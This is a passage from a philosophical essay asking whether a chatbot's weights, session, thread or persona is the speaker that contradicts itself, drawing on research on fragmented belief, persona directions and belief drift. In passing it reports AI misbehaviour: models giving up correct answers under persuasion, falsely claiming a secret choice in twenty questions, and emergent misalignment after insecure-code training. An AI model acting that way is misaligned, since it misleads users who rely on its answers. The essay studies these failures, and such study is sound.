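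*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) supports the reading that nothing is asserted until a session produces text. It gives a simplified account of where training text comes from, in which people with various beliefs and desires each write a document with an intention that fits those beliefs and desires. Each document is fairly coherent, though the whole collection isn't. A model trained on the collection starts without a commitment to any particular set of beliefs. The beginning of a document narrows down what sort of author might have written it, and the model continues the text as such an author might. In the house-sale example, the weights would not be committed to either view. The likely authors would include some who know about the Act and some who don't, and the first few words of the reply would settle which kind the rest resembles.

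The library comparison also has critics. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the idea that even a model's new sentences can inherit their meaning from human writing, as a photocopy does. But they argue that the idea faces a problem when a model's text refers to something no human text had referred to before.

Unanimous answers are also a problem for the view that the weights are committed to nothing. If a chatbot says that Paris is the capital of France in every session, however the question is worded, it seems perverse to insist that each session arrived at this on its own. Training has also changed since 2022, and companies now work hard to make one character the default. The weights of a current chatbot therefore make some answers more likely than others before a session begins. On the house sale, "not binding" is the more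 likely answer, but only by 70% to 30%.

### Chalmers's objections to the model as a speaker

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people talk to virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory, not to abstract models. On his view, then, the weights are not the speaker. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons he gives for rejecting the model as the speaker.

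One objection is that a model is an abstract mathematical function, defined by the network's design and its list of numbers, and would exist in the same sense if no computer ever ran it. An abstract function can't owe Ana anything, any more than the number seven can. Beckmann and Butlin's proposal suggests a reply, since it concerns models that are actually running, and they allow that a single mind could be present in all the servers that run one. It isn't absurd for something scattered to have obligations, because companies are scattered too. But this reply makes it harder to count speakers. If Ben downloads an open model to his laptop and Ana uses a copy on a server in Texas, it is unclear whether they have one speaker or two. On the abstract view they have one, because both copies compute the same function, and that is what made the argument from a common source look so simple.

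Chalmers also objects that the thing Ana talks to changes during a conversation, while the model doesn't. If she pastes in the text of the Act, her later answers will probably improve, but the weights will stay the same. This helps the case for self-contradiction, because it ensures that the two commitments overlap in time, but it also creates a problem for treating the weights as a bearer of commitments. A bearer has to answer challenges, and nothing Ana types can make the weights respond. Any reasons or withdrawals she gets will be in her session. Forgetting is therefore no longer the issue, since even a woman who forgets every conversation can answer for her claims while it lasts, which the weights can't do. Of the three objections, this one seems the most damaging to the idea that the weights have obligations to anyone.

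The remaining objection is that a model's behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit any one description. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman accepted this objection in 2025, according to Beckmann and Butlin. They start from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. They think no such attribution works for a whole model, because the model that gives Ana legal advice will also write as a pirate or a prosecutor if a user asks. They get better predictions by attributing beliefs and desires to the model as it runs in a single conversation, where it tends to be helpful, honest and harmless and also pursues whatever goals the prompt sets.

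However, role-play is weak evidence against treating the model as the speaker, since an actress can play Lady Macbeth without changing her views on murder. Graham and colleagues found that commercial models look much steadier when role-play requests are set aside. Beckmann and Butlin add that the objection depends on how companies train models. If training removed every character but one, a model would have a single steady set of dispositions, and it would again be reasonable to treat the model as the mind.

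The objection also means that any "yes" must be qualified. A speaker can contradict itself only if it is somewhat consistent, because otherwise there is little reason to attribute all the answers to one speaker. The weights could qualify if their answers conflict on a few questions and are consistent on the rest, but if the answers conflicted on every question, the weights would seem more like several speakers.

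### Does the contradiction disappear at a lower temperature?

Suppose two companies run the same weights, one at a temperature of 1 and the other near zero. The first company's users get fourteen "no" answers and six "yes" answers, while the second company's users all get "no". If the contradiction depended on the weights alone, both companies' users would get contradictory answers. So it must depend at least partly on how the software draws tokens.

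Someone who thinks the weights do contradict themselves can reply that the disposition to give both answers remains, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it doesn't break when it falls. The score for "No" is still only 0.847 above the score for "Yes", and the "yes" answers will return when somebody raises the temperature.

That is right about the disposition, but being disposed to contradict yourself isn't the same as doing it. A solicitor who never drinks, but would give the opposite advice if she were drunk, hasn't given anyone conflicting advice. A high enough temperature would also make almost any model sometimes answer "yes". If the gap between the scores were 10 instead of 0.847, the model would answer "yes" about once in 22,000 sessions at a temperature of 1, but 27% of the time at a temperature of 10. If we count every disposition that some temperature could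 reveal, we again have to say that the weights are committed to everything.

The difference between a gap of 0.847 and a gap of 10 is still present in the weights at every temperature. It is a difference in how strongly the weights favour "no", which fits the credence reading better than the idea that they hold two opposite opinions.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* uses a thought experiment to make a point about identity over time, but it also helps here. A man lists things he could do, such as eating a pizza or going for a walk, gives each a probability, and commits himself to whichever one a random sampler picks. If it picks the walk, he is committed to going for a walk but not to eating the pizza. He is bound by the result because he decided beforehand to abide by it. The weights contain a list of probabilities but no such decision, so the example gives us no reason to treat them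 as committed to whatever the software draws.

The temperature argument applies only to differences that come from chance. Even at temperature zero, two wordings of a question, such as "Is it binding?" and "Can the seller back out?", can still get incompatible answers. Since sampling can't explain these differences, they are better evidence than chance differences that the weights themselves contain incompatible views. Philosophers have a theory of how one believer could hold such views.

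### Fragmented belief

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalls holding three beliefs about Princeton that could not all be true: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explains that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. No fragment contained all three, so he never believed their absurd conjunction. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

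Fragments also keep a contradiction from committing a speaker to everything. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If the agreement is binding, then either the agreement is binding or the Moon is made of cheese. If the agreement is also not binding, it follows that the Moon is made of cheese. On Brandom's view, speakers are committed to the consequences of what they claim, so a single contradiction would seem to commit them to every claim. Lewis rejects the inference about the Moon because it combines premises from different fragments. He counts something among his beliefs only if a single fragment supports it.

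Lewis allows a stricter rule, on which a person believes only what every fragment supports. By that rule the weights would be committed to neither answer about the house sale, so they wouldn't contradict themselves. But the stricter rule can leave out things a person has explicitly affirmed. The answer Ana received explicitly said "binding", so if it commits the weights at all, the more permissive rule suits the case better. The weights would then contradict themselves about house sales without being committed to the claim that the Moon is made of cheese.

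Andy Egan, who has defended fragmentation since 2008, offers examples that resemble a chatbot's behaviour more closely. In *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021), Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course". Both questions require the same information. A low credence in "Gretl" would explain her first answer and a high one her second, but no single credence explains both. If a chatbot gives "binding" a 5% chance under one wording and a 60% chance under another, no single credence explains its answers either.

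In Egan's other example, someone's television goes off in a power cut, and they go upstairs to check email on a computer that needs the same electricity. They know how computers work but fail to use that knowledge at that moment. Ana's session may have gone wrong in the same way. The weights evidently store something about the 1989 Act, since the Act came up in Ben's session, but the reasoning in Ana's session relied on the general rule about spoken contracts and never used that information.

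The comparison is weaker when only chance separates the answers. Which of Lewis's fragments was active depended on whether he was on the street or on the train, but Ana's and Ben's sessions began in identical situations. If the reply gives its reasoning first, one could say that the first few tokens create a new situation, and that a reply that has already mentioned the Act activates a different fragment from one that hasn't. But if the reply opens with "Yes" or "No", there is no earlier difference to activate one fragment rather than the other.

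Some philosophers doubt that fragments explain anything even in people. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that the word doesn't refer to anything psychological in the usual examples. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* raises the worry that fragments are either "explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". For chatbots, a "binding" fragment would be lightweight if it were only a name for whatever produced six answers. It would explain more if it also guided other answers. To test for this, researchers could start new sessions with a sentence about the general rule on spoken contracts, then ask whether the seller may take a higher offer, whether the buyer can sue and whether either side needs to sign anything. If the answers all fitted "binding", and all fitted "not binding" when the opening sentence mentioned the Act instead, that would be a reason to speak of two fragments.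 The test would also exclude the flat-Earth speech, provided that the belief in a flat Earth vanished when the role-play ended.

### What would put it right

Unlike a solicitor who finds that she has given two clients opposite advice, the weights cannot contact one of the users and retract an answer. If fragments explain the split, the remedy is further training that makes the model draw on the Act whenever somebody asks about a spoken agreement to sell a house. To reduce "yes" from 30% to 1% at a temperature of 1, training would have to widen the gap between the two scores from 0.847 to about 4.6. Lowering the temperature would make "yes" rarer without changing that gap.

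The training has to aim at getting the law right, not just at making the answers agree, because unanimous answers can be wrong. Lewis restored consistency by finding out which way the street and the railway ran and giving up both of his earlier beliefs about them, rather than keeping whichever felt stronger.

If the weights instead have a credence of 0.3, better calibration would be enough to stop the overstatement. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance are true. Training could teach the model to report its uncertainty rather than a flat yes or no. The agreement would still not be binding, so a model that learned the law properly would help Ana more than one that accurately reported its doubts.

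Either way, the company does the retraining, which produces a different list of numbers. Strictly, if the weights are the speaker, a new speaker has replaced the one that contradicted itself, and the old one hasn't corrected anything. Ana still has "binding" on her screen and won't know about the change unless somebody tells her.

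## Is each session a separate speaker?

Unlike the weights, Ana's session can answer a challenge. If she objects that a sale of land must be in writing, the next reply can defend the claim or withdraw it, and nothing changes in Ben's session. This meets most of the conditions for being a speaker under the commitment accounts. If commitments belong to the session, the twenty answers about the house sale come from twenty speakers, six of whom are wrong. Each has only one commitment about the sale, so none of them contradicts itself. They disagree in the ordinary way, as Ana's uncle and Ben's aunt do.

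To defend this view, one has to explain what makes a conversation one speaker, because the hardware doesn't divide up that way.

### What holds a conversation together

A chatbot service might process Ana's first question on a server in New York and her second on one in Texas, while the New York server is also working on Ben's question. If the speaker were a piece of hardware, Ana would be talking to two speakers in one conversation and sharing one of them with Ben.

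A virtual instance is a model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines do the computing. If the speaker is a virtual instance, Ana is talking to a single speaker unless the service changes models partway through, for example by sending an easy question to a fast model and a harder one to a reasoning model. Chalmers therefore prefers a unit that can survive such a change, the thread. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definition of a thread as a series of instances, each the successor of the one before. On this definition, one instance is the successor of another if the service passes it the earlier one's conversational history, including the latest input and output, as context.

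Beckmann and Butlin list five things that Chalmers wants from whatever it is we talk to:

- Interactivity: it really does process the user's words and produce the replies.
- Persistence: it lasts through the conversation.
- Coherence: its apparent beliefs and desires fit together.
- Faithfulness: the beliefs and desires that a theorist attributes to it are the ones it appears to have.
- Unity: it is a single system.

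A piece of hardware lacks persistence, and so does a virtual instance when the model changes. A thread has persistence, but its unity is rather weak, since two models in two data centres are joined only by one having received the other's text. In the house-sale example, the choice between the two views makes no difference, because the service never passes Ana's history to Ben's session, so there are twenty virtual instances and twenty threads.

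The choice does matter if the answers within Ana's own session conflict. Suppose a fast model tells her that the agreement is binding, and a reasoning model answers her next question by telling her that it isn't, without mentioning the earlier reply. If the speaker is the thread, it has contradicted itself, whereas if the speaker is the virtual instance, two speakers have disagreed. The thread seems the better choice for commitments, because the second model received the first answer as part of its own side of the conversation, and Ana, who may not know about the switch, can reasonably expect the next reply to account for both answers.

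Chalmers compares chatbots to *Severance*, a television series about office workers whose memories of work and home have been surgically separated. Congdon reports that he leans towards psychological accounts of personal identity, on which memory matters more than the body. Suppose a solicitor who has had the operation tells Ana at the office that an agreement is binding, then tells Ben at home that it isn't. On a psychological account, two people who share a body have disagreed. Ordinary forgetting is different, because a solicitor who forgets Monday's conversation can read her notes and recognise the advice as hers, while the woman at home would read the office notes as a stranger's.

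Chalmers claims only that chatbots have "quasi-beliefs", meaning that their behaviour can be interpreted as if they had beliefs. He allows that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs too. A vacuum cleaner has no commitments, so whatever gives a thread commitments must be something more than quasi-beliefs, such as its ability to respond to challenges.

#### What attention carries forward

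Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread because of how the network uses earlier text. For each token, parts of the network called attention heads compute a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds information. The software stores both in the KV cache. At each later token, the heads compute a query, compare it with the stored keys and take in information mainly from the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, an open model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions, or 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

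These connections can carry something like a plan. Researchers gave the model Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line, which it ended with "rabbit". They found that an internal pattern for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. In Ana's session, a pattern representing the general rule on spoken contracts might influence later replies in a similar way. No such pattern passes from Ana's session to Ben's, even if one chip processes both.

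Changing the model breaks the connections, because keys and values work only with the weights that produced them. The new model must build its own cache from the transcript, and might lead up to "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains one mind after another. Moving the same model to another server disrupts the connections much less. The service usually rebuilds the cache there too, but the same weights and text produce almost exactly the same internal states.

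This might seem to imply that Ana's and Ben's sessions were a single speaker until the first word of each reply, since both typed the same words to the same model and their sessions were in almost the same internal state just before that point. Beckmann and Butlin can answer that a rebuilt instance continues an earlier one because the earlier one's states produced the transcript. Nothing in Ana's session produced Ben's transcript, so the two sessions were separate even when their states were nearly identical.

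### Does any speaker last through a conversation?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denied in 2025 that a chat has a lasting speaker. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his argument before arguing against it. He argues that every step in a conversation is a separate processing event, so ten exchanges might involve ten copies of the model in ten data centres. Only a written record continues from one step to the next. Birch compares this with seeing a different doctor at every appointment, even if each may get full notes from the last. He calls the apparent companion in a chat a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

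If Birch is right, dividing the chatbot into one speaker per session doesn't go far enough. The chatbot might tell Ana that the agreement is binding and, two minutes later in the same session, that it isn't, without any single speaker having contradicted itself.

Congdon would divide conversations even more finely. A service could in principle alternate between two companies' models at every token. Congdon expects the text would still make sense, and concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens. But then no speaker would last long enough to finish the sentence "The agreement is binding", let alone defend it. If anyone asserted that sentence to Ana, the speaker must have lasted longer than one token.

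Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that attention provides far more continuity than a transcript could. Keeling and Street reply that the doctors differ in their memories and temperaments, whereas two running copies of one model are functional duplicates. A second doctor who perfectly duplicated the first, memories included, would presumably be psychologically continuous with her. Keeling and Street admit that their reply fails when a service switches between different models.

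Keeling and Street therefore also argue, more generally, that the character a user talks to emerges from the conversation, as the user and the model each anticipate what the other will do, and isn't inside any model. They count the character as real because attributing beliefs and desires to it is the efficient way to predict how the conversation will go. On this account, Ana and Ben each helped to create a different character. The proposal depends on a contested theory of mind, which Keeling and Street adopt without argument.

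Even if Birch is right about minds, conversations might still have commitments. A parish council is still bound by the commitments recorded in its minutes after all its members have changed, even though the minutes are not a mind. Similarly, a transcript could record what the chatbot has told Ana and not retracted.

### A separate record for each dialogue

In 1970, the logician C. L. Hamblin designed dialogue games in which players' commitments depend entirely on such records. Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, set out the rules of one. White and Black take turns, and each has a "commitment store", a finite list of statements. The main moves are:

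- "Statement S" adds S to the speaker's store. It also adds S to the hearer's store, unless the hearer questions or disowns it.
- "Why S?" requires the other player to support S, deny it or disclaim commitment to it.
- "No commitment S" removes S from the speaker's store, unless S is an axiom of the game.
- "Resolve S" requires the other player to disclaim either S or its negation.

In Ana's conversation, "binding" goes into the chatbot's store, and into Ana's too if she accepts it, while in Ben's conversation "not binding" goes into the chatbot's store. "Resolve" is meant for a player who is committed to both a statement and its negation, and neither Ana nor Ben is talking to one. Hamblin didn't require stores to be consistent, because a player would then have to notice even remote consequences of everything in the store. He also insisted that a commitment need not be a belief.

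Separate stores are compatible with there being only one speaker. The solicitor who advised both Ana and Ben would also have a consistent store in each dialogue, and she contradicted herself. Hamblin's rules keep track of what White has said in one game, but they don't determine whether White on Monday and White on Tuesday are the same person. Separate stores are still useful for showing what each user can see and object to.

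### The regenerate button

Many chatbots have a button that generates a new version of the latest reply. Suppose Ana presses it under the reply "binding" and gets "not binding". The two replies conflict, but they follow the same earlier messages and appeared in the same window.

The model normally produces the new reply without receiving the old one. Attention connects each reply to Ana's question but not to the other reply. In Chalmers's terms, the conversation has forked into two threads with a common beginning. Since this was Ana's first question, the model received the same text it would have received in a new session. So if Ana's and Ben's sessions are separate speakers, Ana's two replies should come from separate speakers too.

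The shared history matters more when the fork comes later. Suppose the chatbot told Ana that she didn't need a survey, and she later regenerated its reply about the contract. Both versions of the reply come after the survey advice, so she can hold either version to that advice, but not to what only the other version said. Strictly, each branch of the conversation has its own commitments, so it is accurate to assign them to a session only if nobody forks it. Smolin and Wilder forked conversations on purpose when they copied the same reasoning into five new runs.

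Regenerating an answer doesn't withdraw it, because the model produces the second reply without any information about the first. If Ana asked a solicitor to think again and got the opposite answer, the solicitor would have taken back her first answer, at least by implication, because she would know what she had said. Ana also discarded the model's first reply herself, and a hearer can't retract a claim on the speaker's behalf.

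Many users would probably still feel that one chatbot had given both answers, which is some evidence against separate speakers. But that impression may depend a lot on how the replies are displayed. The computation could have been the same if the second reply had opened in a new window under a different name.

### An object that was never chosen

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the same button to show that a chatbot may answer questions about an object it never chose. In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot in the first role says it has thought of an object, but it doesn't settle on one. It produces each answer to fit the earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot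 will sometimes name a different object that also fits. Shanahan and colleagues point out that this couldn't happen if it had chosen an object at the start.

*Demystifying the oracle*, a 2026 paper about teaching students this point with a simplified version of the game, compares the chatbot's behaviour to a "surprise" version of twenty questions described by the physicist John Wheeler. In Wheeler's version, the players secretly agree not to choose a word, and each may answer as he likes as long as some word fits all the answers so far.

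Suppose the chatbot says "I was thinking of a hamster" and, after Ana presses the button, "I was thinking of a mouse." Every earlier answer is true of both animals, but these two reports can't both be true if there was only one object. Attributing the replies to two speakers removes the self-contradiction, but both reports are still false because neither branch had an object in mind.

#### Asking before the reveal

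Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested for a hidden choice throughout the game. They gave a model a list of ten numbers or ten other items and told it to select one secretly. Another model then asked it yes-or-no questions. After every turn, they copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked there which item the model had selected. The main game continued without this question, so the answer couldn't influence the next turn.

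They also used a judge model to look for contradictions among the answers in the game itself. For models running without extended reasoning, they found:

| Model | Named item changed, numbers | Named item changed, other items | Contradictory answers, numbers | Contradictory answers, other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% of turns | 23% of turns | 0% of games | 0% of games |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% | 0% |
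| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% | 3% |

Each of the four models named a new item at least once in at least 95% of games. GPT-4o did so in every game, and the judge never found its answers contradictory. A user playing against it would have had no reason to suspect that there was no fixed object.

Luo and colleagues ran these versions at temperature zero, so the changes can't be due to random draws. The difference between one test and the next was that the conversation had grown by a question and an answer. Luo and colleagues describe the model's goal as drifting, but the named item would also change if the model never had a goal and made up an item each time it was asked.

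Extended reasoning didn't reliably help. With it, DeepSeek changed its choice more often when choosing numbers, at a rate of 54%, though contradictions fell from 81% of games to 29%. Training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, produced a similar mismatch. One method reduced changes from 37% of turns to 14%, but contradictions still occurred in every game. Another reduced contradictions to 14% of games, but changes still occurred on 32% of turns. Keeping a choice and giving compatible answers therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

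The rabbit experiment shows that a model can keep an unspoken plan, at least for one line of verse. That plan affected every word leading up to the rhyme. A secret object affects less of what the model says, because many answers would be the same whichever of several objects it had chosen. This may explain why the two results differ, but neither experiment tested it.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could keep to one object by recording it in notes hidden from the user, and Luo and colleagues report that the shifting stops when the selected item is in the text that the model receives. It seems safest to attribute to a session only the commitments that its text contains, much as with Hamblin's stores. Ana's session may have had no opinion about handshake deals before it produced "binding", but from then on it was committed to that answer.

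### How far apart sessions can drift

Sessions that begin alike can end with opposite answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two positions, gave them a task and then asked again. GPT-5's stated choice shifted in 54.7% of cases after it spent ten rounds debating another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it by giving information. Claude 4 Sonnet's choice shifted less often, in 24.9% and 27.2% of cases respectively.

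Texts not chosen to persuade GPT-5 affected it less. On political questions, it shifted in 13.5% of cases after reading long documents and in 1.7% after doing its own research. Grok 4 shifted in 27.2% of cases after reading. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which their actions implied a position, and GPT-5's actions changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate. In longer persuasion tests, stated choices changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew.

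Chance could account for part of the shift, since a model that gives mixed answers to a question will sometimes change its answer when asked again. The 1.7% shift after research suggests that GPT-5 was very steady on the political questions, but the debates were about other subjects. Geng and colleagues also told each model which side to argue, so some of the shift may come from the model staying in its assigned role.

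Predicting what Ana's session will do next may therefore require her transcript as well as the weights. For those who think beliefs are whatever best predicts behaviour, that is a reason to attribute beliefs to sessions. It is weaker evidence that sessions are separate speakers, because a person who loses an argument and changes her mind is still the same person. Drift also can't explain the original fourteen-to-six split, since each of the twenty sessions contained only one question.

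One could try to connect two sessions by copying text from one into the other. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on seven models in *Who Flips?*. When a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong answer, sometimes adding that the model had produced the argument in an earlier session. This label made every model give up its correct answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4%.

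So telling a chatbot that it wrote an argument does have some influence, because it then gives way more often when the argument is wrong. But that isn't the same as taking responsibility for the argument, as a solicitor would if she found an old letter in her own handwriting and had to decide whether to stand by it or correct it. If Ben pasted Ana's reply into his session and labelled it as the chatbot's own, the chatbot might just abandon the correct answer it had given him.

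### Does this excuse every inconsistency?

If each session is a separate speaker, no chatbot can contradict itself across sessions, however much its answers vary. Graham and colleagues' insecure-code model would be no more self-contradictory across sessions than a model that always gave the same answer. This view is as uninformative as treating the weights as committed to everything they might produce, which made every chatbot count as contradicting itself.

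Someone who thinks each session is a separate speaker can reply that inconsistency is still a fault. Suppose a bank trains twenty clerks from one manual, and fourteen of them tell callers that a fee applies while six say that it doesn't. No clerk has contradicted herself, but the bank should expect clerks who learned from the same manual to agree, and the split is evidence that the manual or the training is poor. The twenty sessions have far more in common than the clerks, since they use the same weights and received the same question. We can therefore expect them to agree even more closely, and count their disagreements as defects, without treating them as one speaker.

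The sessions' common origin also affects how much confidence each should express. A human solicitor who learns that a colleague disagrees may suspect that the colleague has less experience. Ana's session can't dismiss Ben's on those grounds, because the two began as duplicates with the same evidence. If it were told that fourteen of the twenty sessions had said "not binding", it should stop giving an unqualified "binding" unless it could find a mistake in their reasoning.

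Another objection is that this view creates an absurd number of speakers. A popular chatbot would add millions every day, many of which would produce only one reply. That is strange but not contradictory, and speakers made by software need not be as few or as long-lived as people. They also needn't disappear when the user closes the window. If Ana reopens her saved conversation a week later, the service passes the old history to a new instance, and on the thread view she is talking to the same speaker. She can no longer hold that speaker accountable if she deletes the conversation.

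It is harder to accept that each session is a separate speaker when the same user asks twice. Suppose Ana gets "binding" in the morning, opens a new session in the afternoon and gets "not binding". If she complained, the afternoon session could truthfully answer that it had never told her anything else. A human adviser who had given both answers couldn't say that. But if Ana rang the bank twice and reached two different clerks, the second could fairly say that she hadn't taken the first call, and Ana would take her complaint to the bank.

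So when Ana asks twice, she can rightly complain that the morning's answer was false and that the service has proved unreliable. But if each session is a separate speaker, she can't say that either speaker contradicted itself.

### An apology for another session

Chatbots often apologise for an answer from an earlier session as if they had given it themselves. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a conversation with Microsoft Copilot from October 2024. The user began by saying that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and offered to make sure the information was correct this time. If sessions are separate speakers, Copilot was apologising for another speaker's answer, and nothing in the new conversation showed that the other speaker had given it.

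Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology. Smith requires, among other things, that the person apologising be responsible for the wrong and promise not to repeat it. Copilot's new session wasn't responsible for the old answer. It also couldn't bind the next session, which by default would start with no record of the apology.

They go further and argue that chatbots can't genuinely apologise at all, because they have no beliefs or intentions and can't form long-term relationships. The point about the next session doesn't depend on this stronger claim. A correction can work within Ana's session, where it withdraws "binding" and becomes part of the text used to generate every later reply. But keeping a promise not to repeat the mistake depends on sessions that never received the promise.

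If the product saves notes between conversations, a note about the 1989 Act might prevent the same error in Ana's next session. Magnus and colleagues observe that free versions often lack this feature and that people may turn it off for privacy. They also deny that better answers afterwards would show a change of heart. But they think future chatbots might be able to credibly signal that they will avoid similar errors, which would be more useful to Ana than an expression of regret. A note saved from Ana's conversation could support such a signal only for her.

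## If the persona is the speaker, does it contradict itself?

Ana and Ben would both say they asked the assistant. If they are right, the speaker is a character, and it contradicted itself only if Ana and Ben talked to the same character. Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways of counting characters, which lead to opposite conclusions about the twenty house-sale sessions.

They use "persona" for a stable set of dispositions that people can recognise when it recurs and interpret as a character with beliefs, values and traits. On their model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce its behaviour while a particular persona is active. The helpful assistant is then one mind, present at the same time on every server that runs the model. On their instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a single conversation in which one persona is active. It never extends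 into another conversation, and it ends early if the persona changes.

If one assistant spans all the sessions, it told Ana "binding" and Ben "not binding", meant the same thing by the word both times, and has retracted neither answer. It has incompatible commitments and contradicts itself. If each conversation has its own assistant, twenty assistants gave one answer each and none of them contradicts itself. The two views agree about some other cases:

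| Who gave the two answers | One assistant for all sessions | One assistant per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant, to Ana and to Ben | Self-contradiction | Disagreement |
| The assistant, twice to Ana in one session, with nothing withdrawn | Self-contradiction | Self-contradiction |
| The assistant and then another persona, in Ana's session | Disagreement | Disagreement |
| The assistant to Ana, another persona to Ben | Disagreement | Disagreement |

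On the virtual instance view, the speaker is the model as it runs in one whole conversation, so the third row would also describe a self-contradiction.

### One assistant in many places

Beckmann and Butlin illustrate a scattered mind with Chanda, an engineer in the television series *Pantheon* who exists only as a mind uploaded to a computer. His captors run several copies of him at once and wipe his memory at the end of each day. Every copy has the same skills, temperament and values, and it seems natural to call each one Chanda. Suppose Ana asks one copy about her handshake deal, Ben asks another, and they get opposite answers. We might well say that Chanda gives unreliable legal advice, and want to know which answer he stands by. But the copy that advised Ben could fairly reply that it had never spoken to Ana.

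They also discuss Aura, Chalmers's name for a persona that claims to be conscious and that some users believe they have brought out through long conversations. If a user loses their account and coaxes the same model back into being Aura, it is natural to say that the user has, to some extent, recovered their companion. That seems right about the character, but less clearly so about its commitments. If the old Aura had promised to read the user's novel, the recovered one would have no record of the promise.

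Beckmann and Butlin accept that the lack of memories or intentions linking one conversation to another is a significant disadvantage of the model-persona view. They also accept that the view allows one mind to believe both a claim and its denial. In their example, two users give Aura credible but conflicting accounts of recent events. Beckmann and Butlin think holding both beliefs is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the different beliefs.

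That defence doesn't cover Ana and Ben, who typed the same words. One could treat the reasoning in each session as a separate experience, but a person who works through the same question twice and gets opposite results has learned nothing new in between, and has made a mistake one of those times.

### Evidence for personas inside the network

Both ways of counting would be arbitrary if "the assistant" were only a label for some of a model's outputs. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for personas in the internal activity of three open models. They chose 275 roles, such as consultant, teacher, bard and ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction. They averaged each model's activity over its answers in a role to represent that role as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

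Only 4 to 19 independent directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among the roles. The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models, with professional roles such as evaluators and reviewers towards one end and ghosts and bards towards the other. The models' default assistant was very close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues' "Assistant Axis", defined as the difference between the default assistant's average activity and the average over all the other roles, points in much the same direction.

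The axis also affects behaviour. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, the Qwen model normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

This is good evidence that the assistant corresponds to something in the network, but it doesn't show where one persona stops and another begins, just as a country can have a north and a south without a border between them. Beckmann and Butlin say that the model-persona view needs separate regions with natural boundaries, and they call the evidence for these partial. The main directions also explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity when the models answered ordinary chat messages. Lu and colleagues suspect that much of the rest reflects what the replies were about. They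 didn't test any of the most advanced models, or any that wrote out reasoning before answering.

In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when users asked for practical or technical help, but drifted away when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. A short practical question about a house sale should therefore keep the assistant active in both Ana's session and Ben's.

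### Does a new persona bring new beliefs?

Beckmann and Butlin also cite an experiment as evidence that how a model internally marks claims as true or false depends on its persona. The experiment supports a narrower claim than that. If the broader claim held generally, a change of persona would look very much like a change of believer.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to tell true from false answers using the internal activations of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They then fed the model scripted conversations and tested the probe again. In one script, the chatbot praises the power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe's labels for answers about chakras had reversed, so that it labeled false answers as true. In another, two chatbots argue about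 whether they are conscious, and the labels switched back and forth as the model took each side.

General questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, kept roughly the same marking throughout. The model answered 95% of them correctly after the chakra conversation, compared with 99% before. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and that its knowledge hadn't fundamentally changed. In most conversations, whether a sale of land must be in writing would be one of these general questions.

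Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested models playing historical figures. A model playing Darwin, for example, should accept that light travels through an invisible ether, as people of his time believed. The researchers placed such claims on a scale where 0 is the internal score of an average false statement and 1 is that of an average true one. Training a Llama model on 300 in-character answers for each persona raised the scores by only 0.05. By comparison, emergent misalignment, the kind of broad change that training on insecure code produced in GPT-4o, raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

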